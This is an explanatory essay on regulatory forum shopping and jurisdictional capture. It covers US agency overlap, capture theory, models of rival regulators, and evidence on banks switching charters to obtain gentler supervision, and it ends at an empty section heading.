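# Regulatory forum shopping and jurisdictional capture in the oversight of emerging technology

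## What regulatory forum shopping is

Regulatory forum shopping is a firm's or industry's effort to be supervised by the regulator it expects to treat it best. Suppose a company builds a headband that reads electrical signals from the brain and plays sounds to help the wearer sleep. If the headband legally counts as a medical device, a health agency will want clinical trials before the first sale. If it counts as a consumer gadget, a product-safety agency can do little until buyers report injuries. The company can save years of work without changing either set of rules. It can take the word "insomnia" off the box, or persuade lawmakers to put all such headbands under the product-safety agency.

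Choices of this kind arise often in the United States because Congress seldom gives one agency sole authority over a field. Farhang and Yaver (2016), cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, found that the average law in their count delegates authority to almost three executive agencies. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) report that fifteen federal agencies have some role in food safety alone. They also suggest that firms may sometimes prefer such fragmentation because it lets them play one agency against another.

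### Forum shopping, arbitrage and capture

The term comes from litigation, where it means choosing a court for its favourable judges or precedents rather than for convenience. Plaintiffs do most of it, but Joseph Mead, in *Executive Branch Forum Shopping* (2025), pointed out that defendants do it too, for instance by moving a company's place of incorporation, and that government agencies do it when they arrange their actions so that only a particular court can review them. Lawyers disagree about whether the practice is improper. The legal system tolerates a good deal of it because limits on the choice of court can force people of modest means to sue far from home at great expense. The case for tolerance is weaker in regulation. In a lawsuit, the opposing party can object to the choice of court, and a judge can often transfer the case. A firm usually settles on a regulator before any dispute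 exists, and the customers who might object may never learn that there was a choice.

Political scientists also speak of "regulatory venue shopping". Coen, Guidi and colleagues (2020) studied it in *The logic of regulatory venue shopping*, using a survey of 243 firms in energy, telecommunications, railways, airlines and postal services.

Regulatory arbitrage, a related idea, means restructuring a firm, product or transaction so that a lighter set of rules applies. Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (abstract in TaxProf Blog, 2010) locates it in the gap between a deal's economics and its regulatory treatment, which the parties exploit by rearranging the deal to cut regulatory costs while leaving its economics much as they were. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) defines it in nearly the same way, by the distance between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment.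 Taking "insomnia" off the headband's box is arbitrage, and because the new label also brings a new supervisor, it is forum shopping as well. Either can also happen without the other. A bank that repackages a loan to hold less capital against it practises arbitrage under the same supervisor as before. An industry that lobbies to move itself to another agency shops for a forum without restructuring anything.

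Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it more strictly. The industry must have acted, and intended, to pull regulation away from the public interest, so merely benefiting from a rule is not capture. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and policy. Early theorists such as George Stigler worried mostly about firms acquiring regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced.

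Jurisdictional capture is industry control over which body gets authority, whereas regulatory capture is industry influence over a body that already has it. A single firm can forum shop by trying to choose its regulator, and it may fail. Jurisdictional capture exists when an industry's attempts determine which body regulates it.

The phrase is not yet standard in the scholarly literature. The closest published idea is what Carpenter and Moss call boundary manipulation, which includes preemption, the displacement of state or local rules by federal law, and banks choosing a legal form to get the least rigorous regulator. They class both as corrosive capture, and picking a regulator can damage the rules as much as bending one. But there is good reason to distinguish the two, because an agency that an industry has picked may be entirely honest. Its staff may apply a mild statute faithfully, with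 no favours owed and no jobs promised, and an investigator who looks inside the agency for signs of capture will find none. The evidence is instead in licence applications and in the lobbying record of the bill that gave the agency its authority. Ethics rules for agency staff, a standard remedy for capture, would not stop an industry from picking its regulator.

### How a body acquires authority

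Most regulatory authority begins with a statute, and lawmakers often bargain over which agency gets it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration sets standards for nearly all food except meat, poultry and processed egg products, which the Department of Agriculture regulates. Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations for such divisions. Lawmakers who disagree about how strict a policy should be may give it to two agencies with opposite leanings, expecting a result somewhere in between. Some may want to make capture harder by increasing the number of agencies that lobbyists have to influence. Other overlaps are accidental, created by laws that different Congresses passed decades apart.

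Agencies fill gaps in their statutes by interpreting them. For forty years, American courts helped them do so through *Chevron* deference. Where a statute was silent or ambiguous, a court accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the court would not have chosen (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law*, 2024). The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Agencies still assert jurisdiction, but their claims carry less weight until a court agrees. In 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives such as futures, joined the Justice Department in suing Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois, arguing that its statute gives it exclusive authority over prediction markets, according to Legis1.

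Two agencies with overlapping powers can also divide responsibility in a memorandum of understanding. In a 1954 agreement, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that only one of them would normally bring a case against a given party over prescription drug advertising. These memoranda are often shorter than ten pages. Freeman and Rossi found that courts generally cannot enforce them, that many are unpublished and that no single database collects them. The public may therefore have trouble finding out why one agency handles a product and another does not.

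Jason Marisam's article *The President's Agency Selection Powers* (2013), which Peter Shane reviewed in Jotwell, describes three ways that presidents also assign authority to agencies. When Congress has given a power to the president personally, he can delegate it to an agency of his choice. He can also use his own constitutional powers to involve another agency in a matter that Congress assigned elsewhere. Franklin Roosevelt did this when he required sellers of gas and electricity across the border to get a presidential permit in addition to the one Congress had prescribed. Finally, when several agencies share a field, the president can choose which one leads. An executive order or a simple instruction can be enough, so these assignments are much faster to make than legislation and easier for the next president to undo.

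Sometimes a court creates an overlap that no legislator planned. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act to cover greenhouse gases. This gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over vehicle emissions that depend heavily on fuel economy, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already regulated.

In all these cases a firm has to persuade somebody in government, but where its licence determines its regulator, the firm can choose for itself. A bank's charter, the licence under which it operates, also determines its main supervisor, so a bank chooses a regulator when it chooses a charter, and can choose again by converting to another. The usual example of where this can lead is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings institutions until Congress abolished it.

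### Why congressional committees defend their agencies

A firm that wants a particular regulator often already has allies in Congress, because each agency answers to committees whose members benefit from the agency's reach. King (1994) called committee jurisdictions "policy property rights". He studied House Commerce Committee hearings between 1947 and 1990 and concluded that committees gain jurisdiction gradually, through precedents about which committee receives which bill, and not through formal reform of the rules. No committee has settled jurisdiction over a new technology, so an early bill or referral can establish a claim. Committees rarely give up jurisdiction afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes one House chairman as saying that "nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs".

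Members of Congress whose committee oversees an agency can steer its decisions toward their constituents, take credit for the popular ones and blame agencies under other committees for unpopular ones. When the House debated a carbon-trading bill in 2009, Collin Peterson, the chair of its Agriculture Committee, insisted that the Department of Agriculture, rather than the EPA, certify which farm practices would earn credits. Freeman and Rossi cite this as an example of lawmakers making their votes conditional on the choice of regulator.

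Oversight also attracts donations to committee members. The agriculture committees supervise the CFTC because futures trading grew up around farm goods, although its largest users now include Wall Street banks. The Intercept (2019) reported that Mike Conaway, then the senior Republican on the House Agriculture Committee, had received at least $116,000 since 2010 from the American Bankers Association and from political committees tied to Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, and had repeatedly backed measures that the banks favoured. This does not establish that the donations influenced his votes, since the banks would also support a legislator who already agreed with them. It does show the kind of donations that committee members would lose if the agency they oversee were abolished.

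The CFTC's survival as a separate body fits this account. For decades, reformers have proposed merging it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds. Gramm (1990), testifying for the CFTC, told Congress that the agency opposed any change in jurisdiction, including a merger. Congress left both commissions intact when it rewrote financial law in 2010. Two years later, Representative Barney Frank introduced another merger bill, with support from both parties on the House Financial Services Committee, and InvestmentNews' *Proposal to merge SEC, CFTC will go belly up* identified the agriculture committees as an obstacle.

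### What makes one regulator easier than another

Firms compare regulators on more than the text of the rules. Seven features matter most.

| Feature | Sign of an easier regulator |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A duty to help the industry grow, or no duty to protect its customers |
| Powers | No approval before sale; small penalties after harm |
| Budget | Few examiners for the number of firms |
| Source of funding | Fees from firms that are free to leave |
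| Staff expertise | Dependence on the firm's own account of its product |
| Leadership | Appointees who prefer light rules |
| Openness to private lawsuits | No right for customers or rivals to sue |

The SEC and the CFTC show how much an agency's mandate matters. Better Markets (2025), an advocacy group that favours strict financial regulation, described the SEC as mainly an investor-protection agency and the CFTC as "more of a referee than a protector", because large institutions that can look after themselves dominate its markets. A mandate can also include conflicting goals. An agency with a promotional mandate, a legal duty to help an industry grow, has a reason to hesitate before imposing a costly safety rule on that industry. Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*, which the Cato Institute reviewed, examines whether one regulator can handle conflicting missions. Its cases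 include the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

A firm with a lenient regulator still faces legal risk if its customers can sue, so it may care as much about avoiding those lawsuits as about getting the lenient regulator. Firms can also sue their regulators, but being able to sue is a poor predictor of whether they will. Parrillo found in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy* that businesses in some large industries have long sued their federal regulator routinely, while in others such suits have been rare for 25 years or more.

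These features don form a single scale of leniency, because a regulator can be friendlier, weaker or better suited to the product, and the three differ in how much they harm the public. Officials at a friendlier agency could act firmly but choose not to, and new appointees may choose otherwise. A weaker agency lacks the money or legal power to act firmly whoever runs it, and usually only legislators can fix that. A better-suited agency has staff and tools that fit the product, so the firm spends less and the public remains as well protected.

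Firms usually argue that their preferred regulator is better suited, and sometimes they are right. The headband company could reasonably say that clinical trials designed for implants make no sense for a device that plays sounds. The CFTC's mandate may suit a product that only professional traders buy, but suit it badly once it is sold to the public. One test of the argument is whether the firm would still want the move if its preferred regulator also received the stricter agency's powers and budget. A firm that cares about expertise has little reason to refuse, so one that does refuse was probably attracted by the regulator's weakness.

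### What counts as evidence

Accusations of forum shopping are easy to make because almost any firm has a motive. Carpenter and Moss addressed the same problem with accusations of capture by proposing a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should state a model of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, and that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused part of the move. A comparable test for forum shopping has four parts: a stated preference for one regulator, a switch to it, a change in treatment after the switch, and a worse outcome for the public.

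A stated preference can appear in lobbying papers, testimony or a company's filings to investors, but on its own it proves little. In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator, because it would come to share the railroads' view and shield them from harsher laws. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one interested observer expected.

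A switch is stronger evidence, but firms also change regulators for innocent reasons, such as a merger or a new line of business. A preference and a switch together establish that a firm shopped. Judging whether the shopping worked requires comparing the change in the firm's treatment with that of similar firms that kept the same regulator, because a regulator may have relaxed its approach to everyone that year. A worse outcome for the public is hardest to show and matters most for policy. Successful shopping can benefit the public, as it would if the headband company moved to the product-safety agency, sold its device two years sooner and harmed nobody.

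Real cases seldom show all four. Freeman and Rossi report that after the 2008 financial crisis, large banks repeatedly appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve against the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and appear to have undermined its efforts to make large-scale mortgage modifications and wind up failing banks. The banks' conduct shows which regulators they preferred, and by this account they seem to have received gentler treatment. But no bank changed its supervisor, and nobody in the account measured what homeowners lost. Capture is no easier to prove. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline industry until it was abolished, probably comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they call proof of the airlines' own role in the policy elusive.

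## Why a choice of regulator can weaken rules or improve them

The Civil Aeronautics Board was also one of George Stigler's examples in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the article that launched the modern theory of capture. Stigler noted that the board had not let a single new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. He thought this was normal because "as a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then gets most of the benefit.

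Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, listed four things that an industry can want from government: cash, control over who enters the market, power over competing products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is often a poor choice because it attracts newcomers who share it. Power over competing products worked well for American railroads, which were losing freight to trucks by the early 1930s. Every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railroads less because rail freight travelled long distances. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on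 four-wheel trucks. The pattern fits his theory, though it cannot show who wrote the limits.

Later economists have mostly kept the theory but dropped the claim that it holds "as a rule". An essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's argument that a rule can protect the public on balance and still favour established firms. Large drug companies, for instance, can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective much more easily than small ones can.

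### What a change of regulator is worth

Stigler's reasoning about industries that obtain rules also applies to a firm that wants a different regulator. Suppose compliance costs a firm $10 million a year under agency A and would cost $4 million under agency B. Moving to B would save $6 million a year, or $60 million over ten years, undiscounted. A $5 million lobbying campaign that raises the chance of a move by 20 percentage points is worth 20% of that, or $12 million. The campaign would break even if it raised the chance by just over 8 points. If the firm discounts future savings at 8% a year, the 20-point increase is still worth about $8 million.

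Now suppose B's weaker rules cause $90 million of harm over the same ten years, spread evenly over three million customers. The harm exceeds the firm's saving, so the move leaves society $30 million worse off, but each customer loses only $30. A counter-campaign that cancelled the firm's 20-point gain would be worth $18 million to the customers together and $6 to each of them. Nobody will spend $5 million, or an afternoon reading committee reports, to protect $6. Customers who contribute nothing would also gain as much as those who pay.

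ProMarket (2021) traces this part of Stigler's argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Even a small group of firms has some difficulty organising. If five equal firms shared the $60 million saving, each would expect to gain $2.4 million from the $5 million campaign, so none would pay for it alone. Through a trade association, they could split the cost at $1 million each.

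Elections do little to correct the imbalance. Voters choose a representative for several years, on hundreds of issues at once, and have little reason to study an issue that costs them a few dollars. Stigler argued that if a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect somebody else, while the people who would have paid for the favours never form a coalition. He looked for evidence in professional licensing, which keeps out competitors. He expected employers to oppose licensing because they have both a reason and the means to do so, and he found that members of licensed professions worked for businesses less often than members of unlicensed ones. He said this comparison gave his argument only "a modicum" of support.

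The firm makes the same calculation whether or not the public loses. If A's extra requirements were only duplicate paperwork, B's lighter rules would harm nobody and the $60 million would be a real saving. Lawmakers can therefore use the size of a lobbying campaign to judge how much a firm wants to move, but not whether they should let it.

### Rival regulators as a check on waste

Pessimistic accounts of capture usually assume that an industry faces a single regulator. Tarko and Farrant (2019), in *The efficiency of regulatory arbitrage*, object that most industries face several, with overlapping duties. They use "regulatory arbitrage" to mean forum shopping, and they set out the optimistic case for rivalry between regulators before criticising it. If agency A gives firm X the exclusive right to sell a product, but agency B can license firm Y to sell it too, X's exclusive right is worthless.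 X can foresee this, so it will not lobby A for the right. A firm will spend no more to obtain a privilege than the privilege's value multiplied by the probability that it survives, and a second regulator lowers that probability.

The argument borrows from a 1956 model by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which residents who dislike a town's taxes and services move to another town. Firms may fit the model better than residents, because firms can sometimes change regulators without moving and they spend heavily to learn how policies affect them. In the 1980s, a gas company planning a pipeline in Southern California asked for federal regulation instead of the usual state regulation. Its customers joined the request because federal regulation involved less trouble and was expected to make gas cheaper.

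Tarko and Farrant also offer some broad evidence. Restrictions in the US Code of Federal Regulations rose from about 340,000 in 1970 to more than a million in 2014. Over the same period, an index of economic freedom from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, showed American regulation becoming lighter in practice. They think the most likely explanation is that as agencies multiplied, firms had more ways to avoid each one. This evidence is weak, as they partly concede, because the index relies in places on opinion surveys and neither series tracks which regulators firms chose.

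### When rivalry fails to remove privileges

Their three models test how far the optimism holds. In each, an agency grants a favour, such as a licence, to *N* firms, which repay it with whatever the agency values. The favour has a total value *V*, so each firm's share is *V/N*. Each firm pays its share multiplied by *p*, the probability that the favour holds. Enforcing the favour costs the agency *c* per firm. The agency's profit is therefore

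*pV* − *cN*.

In the first model, the agencies cooperate and none can defect. The probability *p* depends only on the cost of enforcement, so an extra licensed firm adds nothing to the agency's income and costs it *c*. The agency therefore does best by licensing only one firm, which becomes a monopoly.

The second model lets an agency defect by licensing firms that other agencies have shut out. Defection is more tempting when the privilege is worth more to each firm, so a privilege shared among more firms is more likely to last. Tarko and Farrant model this by adding a term to *p* that rises in proportion to *N*. The agency's profit then contains the term (*b* − *c*)*N*, where *b* is the extra income that each additional firm brings. If *b* is greater than *c*, the agency gains by licensing every firm, and the privilege disappears. If *b* is smaller, the monopoly returns.

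The third model replaces these straight-line relationships with exponential ones, which Tarko and Farrant consider more realistic. The number of firms that is best for the agency now falls between one and all of them. Rivalry weakens the privilege without removing it, and Tarko and Farrant call the optimistic view "premature". The three models illustrate a line of reasoning, but their results come from different assumed curves and not from data. In the second and third models, the two terms that make up *p* can add up to more than one, which is impossible for a probability.

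A more serious limitation for questions of safety is that the models leave out harm to outsiders. They describe a favour that is valuable because other firms lack it, so a rival agency can destroy its value by licensing those firms too. An exemption from safety tests, however, saves a firm the same money whether or not another agency exempts its competitors. A rival agency that wants to attract firms will offer the same exemption to more of them. Competition between agencies can thus both break up a monopoly and spread a safety exemption.

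When firms can choose their regulator, some fear a race to the bottom, in which regulators weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep firms. Tarko and Farrant say that such races have been quite rare, although they acknowledge a contrary view in the survey they cite. An industry may also want a stricter regulator for its competitors. In 2008, Congress moved oversight of catfish from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Agriculture, whose inspections were much tougher, largely to protect American producers from Vietnamese imports.

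### Sharing power is different from choosing a regulator

Two regulators can also be harder for a firm to influence than one, provided the firm has to satisfy both. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who are willing to collude with a firm for their own gain. A regulator who alone monitors the firm has a great deal of discretion to use in a corrupt bargain. Dividing the tasks and the monitoring among several regulators gives each less discretion, and competition between them makes it easier for a government to prevent such bargains. The competition result applies where the regulators make offers that the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics, such as its true costs.

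Whether the firm needs one agency or both makes a large difference, as the earlier illustrative figures show. Suppose a $5 million campaign has a 20% chance of winning over either agency, independently of the other, and the firm has no chance without one.

| What the firm needs | Spending | Chance of success | Expected saving | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular agency | $5 million | 20% | $12 million | $7 million gain |
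| Both agencies | $10 million | 4% | $2.4 million | $7.6 million loss |
| Either agency | $10 million | 36% | $21.6 million | $11.6 million gain |

Adding a second agency makes lobbying unprofitable if a firm needs approval from both agencies, but more profitable if approval from either is enough. Forum shopping is possible only in the second case. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, apply this distinction to American banks and suggest that Congress might have done better to create more overlap, so that a bank could not choose to answer only to the weakest of its possible supervisors.

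In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2013), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen classifies the ways lawmakers divide authority by whether agencies share it and whether they cover the whole field. Each arrangement gives firms a different opportunity for forum shopping.

| | Agencies cover the whole field | Some matters have no regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Each matter has one agency at most | The firm must shift the boundary, by lobbying or by changing its product | The firm can also aim for the gap |
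| Agencies share some matters | The firm answers to both agencies where they overlap, unless approval from one is enough | The firm can try to leave the overlap for the gap |

Sharing authority has drawbacks. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, the SEC and the CFTC can each enforce certain rules that the other wrote, so a firm that wants to escape has to worry about both. But enforcement is expensive, and Gersen warns that each agency may wait for the other to pay for it, so two enforcers can produce less enforcement than one. In *Designing Agencies* (2011), Gersen adds that sharing makes it harder to tell which agency to blame for a failure. He also describes models by the political scientist Michael Ting in which duplication improves policy when the agencies' aims are far from those of lawmakers, and worsens it when their aims are close and each agency leaves the effort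 to the other.

When several agencies can each veto an activity, they may also block useful ones. Tarko and Farrant compare them to the old ports along the Rhine, whose separate tolls together made trade prohibitively expensive. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that splitting power between two regulators reduced efficiency at first, but it also reduced what the firm earned from knowing more than the regulators did, and it could help a government that has trouble keeping long-term promises.

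Lawmakers could weigh these effects and use overlap deliberately, for example by giving more authority to whichever agency develops more expertise, as Gersen suggests. But *Duplicative Delegations* concludes that such duplication is generally unintended or a by-product of some other aim, which suggests that lawmakers seldom do this. Unplanned overlap may discipline agencies or let firms avoid a stricter regulator, depending on details that Congress never considered.

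### A supervisor that lives on fees

A race to the bottom also requires regulators who want to keep the firms they oversee, and such regulators are less common than they might seem. Gersen reports only mixed evidence that agencies try to expand, and some have turned authority down. The EPA insisted it had no power over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said for years that it had none over tobacco. An agency funded by fees has a reason to keep a troublesome firm, while one funded by general taxation may be glad to see it leave.

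Consider a second illustrative example. A supervisor collects $100 million a year in fees, and one client pays 15% of that. Tighter supervision would lower the chance that the client collapses this year by two percentage points. A collapse would cost the supervisor itself $150 million in investigations, legal bills and lost business, so tightening is worth 2% of $150 million, or $3 million, to the supervisor. But the client may respond by leaving, and would take $15 million in fees with it. Leniency pays when

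increase in the chance of departure × $15 million > $3 million,

that is, when tightening makes the client more than 20 percentage points likelier to leave. More generally, the threshold is the supervisor's benefit from being strict divided by the fee at risk. If the supervisor would save $5 million in examination costs once the client had gone, only $10 million is at risk, and the threshold rises to 30 points. A client that paid $2 million could not buy leniency even by making its departure certain.

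If a collapse would cost depositors and taxpayers $2 billion, however, tightening is worth $40 million a year to them, far more than the entire fee. A supervisor that had to bear that loss would tighten even if the client left. The client does not have to threaten anyone to get lenient treatment, because the supervisor's managers can do the arithmetic themselves.

### When choice harms the public

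A choice of regulator is most dangerous when the harm falls on people who neither choose the regulator nor deal with the firm. A firm that bears the cost of its own accidents has some reason to want a competent supervisor, but one whose failures injure passers-by or leave taxpayers with the bill can save money under a weak supervisor while others bear the losses. In the first example, a $60 million saving came with $90 million of harm to others.

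A regulator that depends on fees has a reason to accommodate the firms it supervises, and easy switching makes their threat to leave credible. A firm will leave if stricter supervision is a greater burden than moving. A supervisor can tighten a good deal before losing firms if switching requires a new licence, months of delay and new systems, but even small differences in strictness matter if it takes only a form. Economists have studied banks closely because they can have both fee-dependent regulators and an easy way to switch between them.

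The fourth condition is that outsiders cannot easily observe the quality of supervision. Customers might avoid a firm with a poor regulator if they could tell that the regulator was poor. Usually they see only that the firm has a licence, and a careless supervisor can look as good as a careful one for years. By the time a failure exposes the poor supervision, the officials who chose leniency may have left.

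The best argument for choice is that a regulator can be wrong, and lawmakers with only one regulator have nothing to compare it with. Suppose one agency requires trials before a product goes on sale, while another requires the maker to track its users afterwards. If similar products go through both agencies, lawmakers can compare the injuries and delays, then adopt the better method. But the comparison works only if lawmakers can see the injuries and attribute them to the right product. It can also mislead them because firms choose which agency to approach. If firms with the riskiest products prefer the second agency, its injury record will look bad even if its method is sound.

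Choice can also free firms and customers from an obstructive agency. Tarko and Farrant argue that officials at the Food and Drug Administration have reason to be too cautious, because approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous causes a scandal, while the patients who suffer when a good drug is delayed attract little attention. The agency also has no competitor to expose the harm its caution does. Tarko and Farrant would let private certifiers compete to test drugs. A certifier would lose clients if it demanded pointless tests and lose its reputation if it approved dangerous drugs.

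Supporters of regulatory markets point to industrial equipment, where such a market already works. In the late nineteenth century, each American state set its own rules for pressure vessels such as boilers, and a manufacturer needed a separate licence in every state where it sold them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private body, wrote a common safety code and persuaded states to drop their own. The buyers were businesses with engineers who could inspect a boiler, and explosions made failures obvious.

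Medicine meets more of the dangerous conditions. Patients often cannot tell whether a drug cured them or they would have recovered anyway, and a side effect may appear years after the certifier collected its fee. In the second example, that delay would shrink the $3 million benefit of being strict, so a smaller risk of losing the client would make leniency more profitable. Drugs can also harm people who never took them, as when overuse of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria. Tarko and Farrant acknowledge that certification is harder to defend where the harms are public.

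The change of regulator for the Californian pipeline is easier to defend. The customers who paid for the gas wanted it as much as the company did, and they could see its effect in their bills. Their support is weaker evidence about the safety of people living beside the pipe, who were not part of the agreement.

Even where choice is useful, firms do not benefit equally. Comparing regulators and contesting their decisions costs money, and Tarko and Farrant expect large companies to afford this more easily. A small company may stay with an obstructive agency while its larger competitor moves to a better one.

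## How banks and fintech firms choose a charter

A company that wants to open an American bank can seek a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, or a state charter from a state banking department. The OCC supervises national banks. A state bank answers to both the department that chartered it and a federal supervisor, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it does not.

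Charters once differed widely in what they let a bank sell and where they let it open branches. Most of those differences have gone, according to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), and many observers think banks now choose mainly on the cost of supervision and how accessible the supervisor is. Small banks tend to prefer the states, which charge lower fees, while large banks that operate in many states tend to prefer the OCC. The Richmond Fed reported that Fifth Third moved to a national charter in 2019 because, the bank said, it would be more efficient not to deal with regulators state by state. National banks also benefit from preemption of some state laws, which many multi-state banks rely on, according to Bank Director's *Is the Grass Greener?*

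A bank converts by applying to the authority it wants to join. It does not need permission from the one it is leaving (Rezende 2014, *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*). Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, reported that approval typically took 15 to 30 days and counted 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. About one bank in nine changed at least once. A third of the changes followed mergers, when two banks with different regulators had to settle on one.

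Fees give supervisors a reason to care when banks switch charters. Fees from national banks fund almost all of the OCC's budget, and state banking departments charge fees too. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost 2% of its budget. When its successor, J. P. Morgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

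In 2009 federal supervisors issued guidance against switching charters to escape discipline. Under the guidance, supervisors were to refuse conversions by banks with serious unresolved problems and leave a converting bank's rating in place. The Dodd-Frank Act later added legal limits. The rating, called CAMELS, runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank rated 3 or worse faces more examinations, often higher fees, and sometimes orders to change its business.

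### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Because banks choose their own charters, comparing state banks with national banks would not show which supervisors are stricter. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying banks that had no choice of examiner. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. The schedule does not depend on the bank's health, so over several rounds both kinds of examiner should see the same bank in similar condition.

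The study covers routine examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so ratings tended to worsen after a federal examination and partly recover after a state one. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital under federal supervision, though their lending grew at the same pace as under state supervision. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived.

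Later events suggest that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. Banks on which they had been tougher than state examiners were more likely to end up in severe distress, and an increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets there at steeper discounts. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these correlations do not prove that leniency caused the failures. They also point out that an economy with no troubled banks would probably have too little risk-taking.

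State examiners went easier on banks when local unemployment was high and when their departments were short of money and trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

None of these banks had changed charter to get a gentler examiner, so the study measures what a bank might gain by choosing its supervisor. The results cover mostly small, healthy banks, because only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation. The federal examiners in the main comparison came from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, so the study does not establish how strict the OCC was.

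### Ratings after a switch

Rezende studied banks that changed charters, using examinations from 1993 to 2012 of commercial banks with assets between $20 million and $500 million. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter received a better rating at the next examination, compared with roughly two-thirds of those that left for a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, a third of those that kept their charter received a better rating, compared with half of those that changed it.

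These figures could simply reflect healthier banks being the ones that switch, since supervisors are supposed to turn weak applicants away. To test this, Rezende used supervisory fees, which can give a bank a reason to switch that is unrelated to its health. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank reaches $50 million in assets. Because a poor rating can raise a bank's fees, he calculated what each bank would pay if fees depended only on its size.

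| Direction of switch | Chance of a rating of 3 or worse without switching | After switching, simple model | After switching, model using fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National to state | 12% | 5% | Almost zero |
| State to national | 13–14% | 4% | Almost zero |

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rezende found that most of the difference between the two models came from their mathematical form, while the fees mainly made the estimates more precise. He also had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to all twenty years. Most of his data predate the 2009 guidance, so the effect may be smaller today.

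Banks improved their ratings by switching between state supervisors and the OCC in either direction, which a simple difference in strictness cannot explain. If state examiners were gentler than the OCC, banks leaving state supervision should have received lower ratings. Rezende's results are consistent with supervisors treating newcomers better than the banks they already oversee, perhaps to attract fees. But ratings may also improve because a new supervisor knows less about the bank or takes longer to examine it.

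Three failed banks illustrate these possibilities, though only Colonial Bank's move looks like an escape from discipline. Colonial left the OCC for a state charter in 2008, while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed the next year. The OCC believed its findings had prompted the move. Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006 with a rating of 2. An OCC official later said that the agency had not known about steps the previous regulators had taken to deal with the bank's problems. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007 and also kept a rating of 2, although the OCC's examiners had noticed significant weaknesses. The OCC's first full examination of Silverton came 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, although the rules allowed at most 12, and the OCC then rated the bank 5.

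If switching inflates ratings, banks that have switched should fail more often than other banks with the same rating, and they did. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had changed charter in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as the others. Among banks rated 2, they were about 50% more likely to fail. In a fuller analysis of failures from 1998 to 2012, the yearly risk was 0.74% for recent switchers and 0.27% for other banks. Rezende claims that a newcomer rated 2 tended to be riskier than an existing client rated 2, but he did not conclude that switching caused the failures.

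### Why other studies look better for switching

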